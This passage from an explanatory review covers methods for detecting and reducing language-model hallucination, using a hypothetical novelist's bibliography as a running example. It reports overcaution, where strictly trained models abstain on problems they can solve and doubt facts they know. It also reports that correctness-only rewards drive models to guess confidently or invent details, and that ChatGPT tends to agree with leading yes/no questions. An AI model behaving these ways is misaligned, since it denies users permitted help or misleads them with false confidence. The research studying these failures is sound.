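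These results are mostly of historical interest, because all six models are long out of date. The researchers called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". The experiments with OpenAI's models and Bing cost about $412 at 2023 prices.

### Removing the items that fail a check

A few months later, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used similar questions to correct an answer before the user sees it. The model works in four steps:

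1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions, preferably without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

The main tests used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. The table shows the average results for 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?"

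| | Draft | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 17% | 36% |
| Correct names per answer | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wrong names per answer | 2.95 | 0.68 |

The check removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the correct ones. Precision doubled, but the final lists averaged only about one name each, and a name on them was more likely to be wrong than right. If the check removed the same shares of Brennick's eight candidates, it would leave about 2.9 true titles and 0.8 false ones. Her three most probable titles would include about 2.8 true ones and 0.2 false ones, so good probabilities would be more useful than this check.

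On harder questions, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films", the best version raised precision from 12% to 22%, while the number of correct items per answer fell only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52.

When the model could see its draft while answering the checking questions, precision on the first set reached only 29%, probably because the model repeated its own errors. Open questions worked better than yes/no questions, with a precision of 22% against 19% on the harder set. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested. "Who wrote *The Quiet Shore*?" is therefore a safer check than "Did Oda Brennick write *The Quiet Shore*?", though GPT-4 did about equally well with both kinds in the earlier experiment.

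The check relies on the same memory that produced the error. It can still help, because Llama answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly, while only 17% of the names in its drafts were right. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers without outside data. GPT-4 did this when it credited Hillier and Lieberman with a nonexistent book.

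### Choosing a cutoff from checked examples

Once every title has a score, the developer needs a cutoff for which titles to keep. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cutoff using held-out questions whose answers people have already checked. Their method, *conformal filtering*, lets the developer pick a probability, such as 80%, and guarantees that the filtered answer will be free of false claims at least that often.

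Suppose a developer has the model list and score the books of nine novelists whose real bibliographies are known. For each novelist, the developer writes down the highest score that any false title received, because the cutoff has to be at least that high to remove all the false titles. In order, the nine values are

0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90

With n examples and a target of 80%, the cutoff is the value in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here the cutoff is the eighth value, 0.60, and the model keeps only titles that score above it.

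The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a tenth novelist is like the other nine, the highest score among her false titles is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with theirs. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the cutoff, so all her false titles are removed. The scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities, but if they separate true titles from false ones poorly, the cutoff will be high and few titles will remain. With only nine novelists, the method can't guarantee 95%, because the formula would require a tenth value.

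If we use Brennick's probabilities as scores, a cutoff of 0.60 keeps four titles, ending with *The Ropewalk*. If the titles are independent, the chance that all four are hers is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 55%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average across novelists, not for each one.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 mathematics problems, all of which they checked by hand. GPT-4 split each answer into separate claims, and each claim's score depended on how many of five new answers supported it. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half of the claims. For the search questions, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims.

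In one of the biographies, GPT-4 had named two books by Luis N. Rivera-Pagán, a Puerto Rican theologian. The filtered version leaves out both titles and says that he "has written several books". The filter keeps vague claims more often than specific ones because vague claims are less likely to be false. For another person, the filter removed everything, and the model recommended a search engine instead. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee protects against false titles but not missing ones.

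*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning, where one step may depend on another. Titles in a bibliography are mostly independent of each other, so the original method suits them better than it suits a proof.

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the held-out ones. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the new questions differ drastically, and that accuracy for one subject or group of users may be well below the target. Accuracy is likely to fall short in this way for obscure authors. If the nine novelists were all best-sellers, the model would probably list few false titles for them, so the cutoff might be only 0.30. Brennick's list would then have five titles and a 25% chance of being entirely correct. A developer could choose a separate cutoff for little-known authors, but this would require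 complete, checked bibliographies for a set of them, which are harder to find.

### Repetition in newer models

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026), Naser tested whether real references recur more often than invented ones in ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Naser checked 69,557 references in four fields against three scholarly databases. In some prompts, Naser asked for papers from memory and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. These instructions conflict when a model remembers only five.

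| Where the reference appeared | Share found in the databases |
|---|---|
| One of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| Two or three of its runs | 88.9% |
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

A reference that recurs across runs is much more likely to be real, which agrees with the 2023 results. But requiring repetition would also discard real references, since more than a quarter of those that appeared in only one run were real.

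The exact percentages deserve less weight. About 42% of references failed the check overall, but the rate was 55.0% for prompts requesting influential older papers and 74.1% for those requesting recent ones. The overall rate can be lower than both only if it includes other prompts, presumably those in which Naser gave the models a list of papers and asked them to choose five. Papers from that list would recur often and nearly always be real, so including them may make repetition look like a more reliable sign that a paper exists than it is when models recall references from memory.

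Naser's matching was also strict, counting a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to a database entry. In a separate check with web search, 71 of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 were real. Counting that group as real lowers the range of hallucination rates across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%.

Comparing answers from different models would have caught the three false titles for Kalai's dissertation, because three chatbots each gave a different one. It wouldn't catch an error that several models had learned from the same web page. Naser also trained a classifier to recognise false references from their text alone. It ranked a real reference above a false one about 83% of the time for models that were not in its training data. But many of its clues came from author lists, years and journal names, so it would have few clues to use in a list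 of novels.

### When several answers are right

A confidence score based on agreement can also be too low when a question has more than one right answer. Suppose a model is asked 20 times which drug can treat a headache, and it says acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. Those eighteen answers are all right, but acetaminophen scores only 30%. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of 15 confidence methods on 12,000 questions. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers, and the model has to give one of them. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 70B.

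| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Confidence the model stated | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Confidence from agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |

The stated confidence was far too high throughout. Agreement was close to the real accuracy when there was one right answer, but when there were several, agreement fell as accuracy rose. It fell more in the 70B model than in an 8B model of the same family (15.4 percentage points against 5.6), probably because the larger model knew more of the right answers and alternated between them.

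This would be a problem if a developer asked repeatedly for "a book by Oda Brennick" and counted the answers. Her lesser-known novels would seem doubtful because the model usually named *The Salt Ledger*. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the different answers. That improves the estimate of whether the model can answer the question at all, but it gives no separate figure for each title. Asking who wrote *Nine Evenings* avoids the problem because that question normally has one right answer. Comparing complete lists also avoids it, because a list can include the lesser-known novels alongside *The Salt Ledger*.

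### Reading the model's internal state

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's internal state to flag invented names, dates and references as the model writes. For training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and reference in thousands of long answers and mark whether it was supported.

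The table compares this approach with stated confidence and agreement. Each figure is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | One right answer | One to six right answers, mixed | Details in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 58% | 56% | – |
| Agreement across samples | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| Internal probe | 98% | – | 90% |

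The short-answer figures in the first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 70B. The other figures come from Obeso and colleagues, who used Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's 98% is for a different set of trivia questions, on which agreement scored 81%, so the probe still had a clear lead.

The 90% score came from a version of the probe that slightly changes the model. A simpler version that leaves the model unchanged scored 87%. Probes trained only on short answers were about ten percentage points worse on long ones, so a developer who wants to mark titles in a list should probably train the probe on lists.

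The best probe flagged 72% of the invented details at a setting where it also wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. The same rates would leave about 4.0 true titles and 1.0 false one from Brennick's eight candidates, a better result than Chain-of-Verification's. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and tasks. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. When they used the probes to stop a model from answering short factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

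Errors in the labels also limit the results. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes are also less suited to errors that connect two real things, such as crediting Maggie O'Farrell with *Migrations*, because neither the author nor the book is invented.

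Anyone can ask a model for a percentage or repeat a question, but the percentages in these tests were poor, and repeating a question takes several extra queries per title. A trained probe needs almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

A model can rank titles perfectly by likelihood and still mislead readers with its percentages, for example if only 60% of the titles it marks 90% are real. A developer can correct the percentages by checking how often titles with each score turn out to be real, but this correction, like conformal filtering, depends on examples that resemble the author being asked about.

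### Estimating how many works are missing

The scores described so far apply only to titles the model has produced. To call its list partial, the model also needs some basis for saying that other works exist.

Turing's method for unseen species, now called the Good–Turing estimate, which OpenAI's researchers used in their argument about birthdays, offers one starting point. A developer can apply it to repeated lists of Brennick's books, where the share of titles that appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next title will be new. A related formula, called Chao1, estimates how many different titles the model would eventually produce:

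estimated total = titles seen + (titles seen once)² / (2 × titles seen twice)

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies both tools to repeated samples from language models. Suppose ten requests produce six different titles for Brennick, of which two appear once, one appears twice and the rest more often. The formula gives 6 + 4/2 = 8, which happens to be the number of books she wrote. But titles that appear only once are often invented. If a librarian finds that neither of these two exists, the four remaining titles all appear more than once, and the estimate drops to four.

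Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, therefore remove false items before they estimate the total. They asked GPT-4o 3,000 times to list 50 human diseases and kept only the names that matched a medical database. GPT-4o had named 589 diseases, and they estimated that it could name 1,096 in all. The database contains 11,872. The method estimates only how many items the model could name, so it would miss any of Brennick's books that the model had never stored. It also needs an outside source to confirm the titles, and a source that can do this for Brennick may well have her full bibliography.

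Asking the model how many books Brennick wrote would take less computation. That number is an ordinary fact that a biography may state, whereas Li and colleagues point out that models give inconsistent or exaggerated answers when asked how many theorems they know. The question about books also has a single right answer, so repeating it is a reasonable check. If the model keeps answering eight, it can list three titles and add that about five are missing. If its answers range from six to twelve, it can't give a number, but it still has good reason to say the list is incomplete.

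## Training models to admit what they do not know

Repeated questions, probes and cutoffs judge an answer after the model has produced it. A developer can also train the model to hold back or express doubt as it writes. Chat models already get some training of this kind, which is probably why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar names by default. It is much harder to train a model to decline only the questions it would get wrong.

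### Learning from the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to mark each answer as sure or unsure. The model first answers every question in a training set. The researchers then add "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong, and train the model on these texts.

The researchers tried this on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The trained models refused 87–99% of the time on three sets of questions that have no answer because they contradict common sense or involve made-up concepts. When given ordinary training on reference answers instead, the same models refused only 1–35% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse.

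A model that refused everything would score 100% on these questions, so they don't test whether it still answers what it can. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) later found that a stricter variant of R-Tuning can make a model abstain on problems it could otherwise solve. The variant replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" whenever the model fails a question in all 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of a set of mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. Without the training, it solved 83.0%.

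The original R-Tuning would do less damage in such a case, since the model still gives its answer along with its doubt. This also suits a bibliography better, because a reader can look up a guess that is marked as one, such as "*The Ropewalk*, but I am unsure." Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two levels of confidence are crude and that a number would be more accurate.

Some benchmarks now measure both kinds of failure. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about things that don't exist, which a model should refuse to answer, and questions about facts from Wikipedia, which it should answer because it was presumably trained on them. Neither test covers a request to list Oda Brennick's books, because the model knows some of them and not others.

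### Why a reward for correct answers teaches guessing

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. For every question, the model writes a group of replies. The training method then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

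A positive advantage makes a reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. A reward for correctness alone gives +1 to a correct reply and −1 to every other reply, including "I don't know". TruthRL instead gives "I don't know" a reward of 0.

Suppose a model is asked for the title of Brennick's first novel and writes four replies, one of which is "I don't know". The table shows how far that reply's reward is above or below the average for all four.

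| The other three replies | Reward for correctness alone | TruthRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +0.75 |
| One right, two wrong | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Two right, one wrong | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| All right | −1.50 | −0.75 |

When the reward counts only correct answers, abstaining never scores better than answering. It scores the same if the model has no chance of being right and worse otherwise, so training removes it. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. Under TruthRL's reward, abstaining scores better than answering when the model's answers are wrong more often than right. This reward is equivalent to the penalty rule proposed by Kalai and his co-authors, with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

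The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model of similar size on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. The table gives Llama's average results when it answered from memory.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning (strict variant) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement, correctness alone | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
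| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut the model's wrong answers by more than half and its correct ones by only about one percentage point. The R-Tuning variant abstained almost as often but lost far more correct answers, so it must have been worse at choosing which questions to decline, at answering the rest, or at both. With TruthRL, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it lost somewhat more correct answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

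The TruthRL model solved 84.6% of the mathematics problems that the R-Tuning variant had mostly declined, and abstained on only 2.7%. Wei and colleagues also tried giving extra credit for "I don't know" on questions that the model had failed before training. This didn't improve the results, perhaps because what the model can answer changes as it trains.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

TruthRL teaches a model to choose between answering and abstaining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer every time and to state a confidence as well. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

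correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns the most on average by stating exactly p, and its expected reward is then p². For *The Ropewalk*, with a probability of 0.70, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45 and claiming to be certain earns 0.40.

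Some penalties for miscalibration would encourage a model to give false answers. With a logarithmic penalty, which is common in forecasting, an answer with an even chance of being right would on average gain 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 for uncertainty, a net score of -0.19. The model could score zero, which is higher, by giving an answer it knew to be false and stating zero confidence in it. RLCR's penalty is small enough that an honest guess always scores higher than a deliberately false answer.

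The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that came with passages of text, some of which lacked the necessary information. The model answered 62.1% of questions correctly when trained with RLCR and 63.0% when trained on correctness alone. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with training on correctness alone. Most of this improvement came from the reward. When the researchers merely asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty first, the gap shrank only to 34 points.

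RLCR did less well on unfamiliar kinds of question. On six other sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points. That was still much smaller than the 46 points after training on correctness alone, or the 40 points before any training. With a 21-point gap, though, a title marked "80%" might be right only 60% of the time. The model also gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 68% of the time on these sets, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who wanted reliable percentages on book titles would probably have to train the model on book titles.

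### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Training that rewards only correct answers is a standard way to make models reason at length. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, examined its effect on abstention. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, of six kinds:

- **Unknown answer:** nobody has established the answer.
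- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary detail is missing, such as a number in a mathematics problem.
- **Underspecified intent:** it is unclear what the user means.

The researchers compared two models trained for reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the models often made up the missing details. When one of the models was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The reasoning frequently contained doubts that the final answer left out.

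The open model Tülu 3 helps to locate the cause, because its developers published a version from each stage of training. The first two stages mostly increased abstention. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct output, reduced it, as expected when a guess can earn a reward and an abstention can't. The RLCR model also reasons before it answers and is better calibrated when it does, so long reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

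A request for Brennick's works fits none of the six kinds, though it might if her newest book made the answer out of date. The request is clear and has a definite answer, which the model only partly remembers. Reasoning may well add true titles to the list, since in the tests by Calderon and colleagues it recovered many facts that models couldn't recall directly. But if the model's training rewarded only correctness, reasoning may also lead it to state doubtful titles without any sign of doubt.

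The models tested in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. A system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) describing when to abstain made them abstain more often, with little loss of precision. Questions with false premises have remained difficult in later work. *TIAR* (2026), which proposes another reinforcement learning method for abstention, reports three sets of results with correct abstention on 96–100% of questions with unknown answers but only 46–47% of those with false premises.

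AbstentionBench's definition of abstention includes replies that answer only part of a question. A partial list labeled as incomplete could therefore count, although the benchmark doesn't test whether the model listed the works it knows best.

### Leaving the decision to a filter

Two papers from October 2026 examine whether a model should learn to abstain at all. The alternative is to let it answer everything and have a separate filter withhold the answers that are probably wrong.

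Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that a model answering only its easiest 5% of questions will make few errors, however poor its judgement, so error rates alone aren't a fair comparison. They therefore adjusted the filter's cutoff until it let through the same share of questions as the trained model answered, then compared the errors.

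The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model had answered 84.3% wrongly. The figure was 84.6% for a filter that declined a question when the original model's repeated answers disagreed in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better than the filter at choosing what to decline. Its lower error rate came from getting more of its answers right.

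This suggested a method called TAPS. The developer first rewards the model only for correctness, which eliminates abstention, and then fits a probe on the model's internal state to decide which answers to show. The table compares the average share of shown answers that were wrong.

| Trained to abstain with | Wrong answers | TAPS, answering equally often |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
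| TruthRL | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a newer reinforcement method | 32.0% | 22.6% |

TAPS's advantage over TruthRL is small and uneven. The researchers also trained versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and TAPS had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Nearly all of that advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two.

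The stronger argument for a filter is that a developer can move its cutoff at any time. Changing how often a TruthRL model answers requires retraining it, and even that may have little effect. When Zhang and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

Other researchers got different results. In the TruthRL paper, the same change in reward raised abstention from 15.4% to 33.7% on questions that came with retrieved documents. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the reward gives direct and effective control over the balance between accuracy and errors. How much control a developer gets may depend on the questions and training details.

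In the second October paper, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on Qwen3-14B with limited computing power. They stated a confidence threshold in each question and trained the model with a matching penalty for errors. The results varied so much between training runs that none of the changes they tested brought a reliable improvement. They note that if every reply in a group is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and the comparison within the group cancels this out. A model that rarely abstains therefore learns little about when to abstain.

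They trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of its own trivia answers, labelled right or wrong, to estimate whether a new answer was correct. This filter worked better than the simple filter, which asks the original model whether its answer is true and corrects its confidence using checked examples. The table shows average results for thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong among answers | Other questions: answered | Other questions: wrong among answers |
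|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Out of 100 trivia questions, the trained filter let through about 26 right answers instead of 16, with four or five wrong ones in both cases. On NQ-Open, a dataset the filter had not trained on, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, and abstaining every time would have scored better. Strict grading explains part of this result, since it rejected some correct answers because of their wording, but correcting a sample of the grades didn't clearly change the outcome.

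One advantage of using a filter for a bibliography is that it can assess each title separately. The same model could then give a short, safe list to someone choosing a novel and a longer one to a librarian who will check it. However, the poor results on NQ-Open suggest that a filter trained on trivia may misjudge the titles of obscure novels.

### Doubt about single claims in a long answer

Most of this training concerns questions with one short answer. A biography is more like a bibliography, because it contains many facts and the model may know only some of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained two models to express doubt about individual facts:

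1. The model writes a long answer, and GPT-4o splits it into single claims and checks them against outside sources.
2. GPT-4o turns false claims into statements such as "I am not sure when she was born" and reassembles the text. The model trains on the result.
3. GPT-4o also writes a bad version, which doubts true claims and asserts false ones. The model then trains on pairs of texts to prefer the good version to its original answer, and the original to the bad one.

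The table shows the average contents of a biography by Mistral 7B.

| | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Statements of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| After step 2 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| After step 3 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

The training removed 77% of the wrong claims but also 31% of the correct ones. These losses are close to those from Chain-of-Verification, though LoGU needs no extra questions once the model is trained. Removing the same shares from Brennick's eight candidates would leave about 3.1 true titles and 0.8 false ones. On two other sets of topics, where Mistral had made fewer errors before training, it lost 9% and 23% of its correct claims.

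To check whether the doubts were justified, the researchers asked the model directly about each fact it had doubted. In Mistral's biographies, it failed to answer correctly 81% of the time. On the other two sets, it failed 55% and 62% of the time, so many of the doubts there were over-refusal at the level of single claims, about facts the model could have stated.

The trained models also expressed doubt more precisely. When the researchers only prompted a model to mention its uncertainty, it tended to say that it lacked detailed information about someone's early life, but after training it was more likely to say that it didn't know the date of birth. Raters found answers most helpful when the researchers had aimed for doubt in 20% of the claims, and less helpful at 60%.

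This approach works less well for titles. Everyone has a date of birth, so a reader of "I am not sure when she was born" knows exactly what is missing. If a model removes *The Ropewalk* from a list, the reader can't tell that a title is missing. The model would have to write "I am not sure whether she wrote *The Ropewalk*", which keeps the title for the reader to check. LoGU's training examples delete the doubtful date and keep only the doubt, so a model trained on them would probably delete doubtful titles too. The average biography lost about 27 claims and gained only six statements of doubt in their place, so most of the missing claims left no trace.

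The same group followed this with a benchmark, *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contains about 4,000 requests for descriptions of people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each request names the aspects to cover, such as a film's director and release date, so the researchers could check every aspect against a known answer. They also asked the model about each aspect separately, five times, and counted the aspect as unknown to the model if it was wrong every time.

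All ten models were told to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, but they almost never did. In long answers, GPT-4 expressed doubt most often, about 6.0% of the aspects it didn't know. The others ranged from 0.8% to 4.0%. When the models did express doubt, the aspect was unknown to them in only 8% to 58% of cases. These last percentages may understate how often the doubt was justified, because an aspect counted as known if a model got it right once in five attempts, and doubt about such a fact is reasonable. The models are also old, and the newest is from 2024.

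Yang and colleagues then trained models on short answers, long answers and a mixture of both. Training on long answers also improved how models expressed doubt in short ones, but training on short answers did not help with long ones. If lists behave like long answers, a model that has learned to say "I don't know" to single questions may still list eight titles for Brennick without marking any as uncertain.

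### A reward for each title

None of the studies cited here trained a model to give a partial list of a person's works or tested how well it could do so. UNCLE comes close, because some of its aspects are lists, such as a film's cast. But it grades each aspect as a whole, marking it correct, incorrect or uncertain, so it can't give credit for naming four actors and admitting there were more.

The existing rewards could be applied to each title separately, with different results. With TruthRL's threshold of 50%, the best list for Brennick would again be her four most probable titles, without confidence marks.

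RLCR's reward would train the model to put a percentage next to each title, but it would also encourage padding. A title with probability p adds p² to the expected total, which is always more than zero. Even *The Quiet Shore*, at 10%, would add 0.01, and the model could keep adding less and less likely titles. A developer could prevent this by subtracting a small fixed penalty for each title. With a penalty of 0.05, the list with the highest expected reward has six titles and ends with *The Harbour Light*, marked 25%. With a penalty of 0.25, it has the same four titles as under TruthRL's reward, but with a percentage next to each.

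TruthRL's training method gives each reply a single advantage, which applies to every word in it. A list with five true titles and one false one could therefore score above average, and the training would make the false title more likely along with the true ones. Training would separate true titles from false ones only over many lists, unless the developer scored each title separately during training as well. Neither reward gives any credit for the sentence "She wrote others that I can't name reliably". The developer would have to reward that separately, for example by checking it against the number of books Brennick wrote.

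## How readers respond to hedges, marks and refusals

A confidence mark beside *The Quiet Shore* is useless if the reader ignores it, as Marco Buscaglia might have ignored marks on the newspaper's summer reading list. Researchers have tested how people respond in similar situations, mostly with single answers to factual questions.

### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes/no questions about medicine. Few people could answer them unaided, but participants could look things up. Most also saw replies from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Four of the eight replies were wrong. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

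The researchers assigned people to four groups at random. One group saw replies without hedges. Two groups saw a hedge at the start of half the replies, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The fourth group saw no replies and had to find the answers themselves.

| | Plain replies | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
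|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with plain replies, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people agree with the AI less, trust its answers less and want to use it less, and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. All four differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects on agreement, trust and accuracy, and these effects could be due to chance. But this doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better, because the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the AI.

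People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising because it was wrong half the time. First-person hedges closed most of the gap in overall accuracy, but people in both hedged groups still did much worse than people without the AI on the questions it got wrong.

### Why random hedges helped

The researchers had placed the hedges at random on right and wrong replies, so the hedges gave no information about which replies were right. They probably helped because people trusted the AI far too much without them. The group that saw plain replies agreed with the AI 81% of the time, though the AI was right only 50% of the time, so almost any reason to doubt it was an improvement.

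In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that hedges on right answers did some harm. The table gives the share of correct final answers in the two hedged groups.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge added 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and took away 3.0 when it was right. If those effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, random hedging would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time, since 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) is 0.74. For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57%. These limits are rough, and people might react differently to an AI that is usually right. Still, they suggest that hedging would do more harm than good for *The Salt Ledger*, which has a 97% chance of being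 Oda Brennick's, but would be well worth it for *The Quiet Shore*, which has a 10% chance.

Each hedge in this experiment applied to one yes/no answer, so it was more like a confidence mark on a single title than a general hedge over a list. People in the first-person group also did better when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge (43.6%, against 33.0% in the group with plain replies). Seeing hedges on some answers may have made them warier of the others. The impersonal group showed no such effect, so this could be chance. If the effect is real, a few first-person hedges in a bibliography might also protect readers from false titles that the model failed to mark.

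### What people think the model knows

Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt at random. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people judge a model's answers from its ordinary explanations, and whether wording that matches the model's actual confidence helps them judge better.

The study's 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had answered multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time, but people's estimates were higher for it only 59–60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.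 The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the models wrote nine versions of each reply, combining three levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, though long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with none). The newspaper's reading list had a few lines of plot under each title, which may have made the invented books more convincing.

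Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two already matched, such as "not sure" for a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better. No participant saw only matched replies. People who saw such replies consistently might learn to rely on the wording and benefit more.

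Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice part, people also chose their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched. People knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Kim's participants could search for the answer, which may be why doubt helped them more.

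A doubtful title is easier to deal with than a doubtful multiple-choice answer, because a reader who distrusts *The Quiet Shore* can leave it out without knowing what Brennick wrote instead.

### Words and percentages

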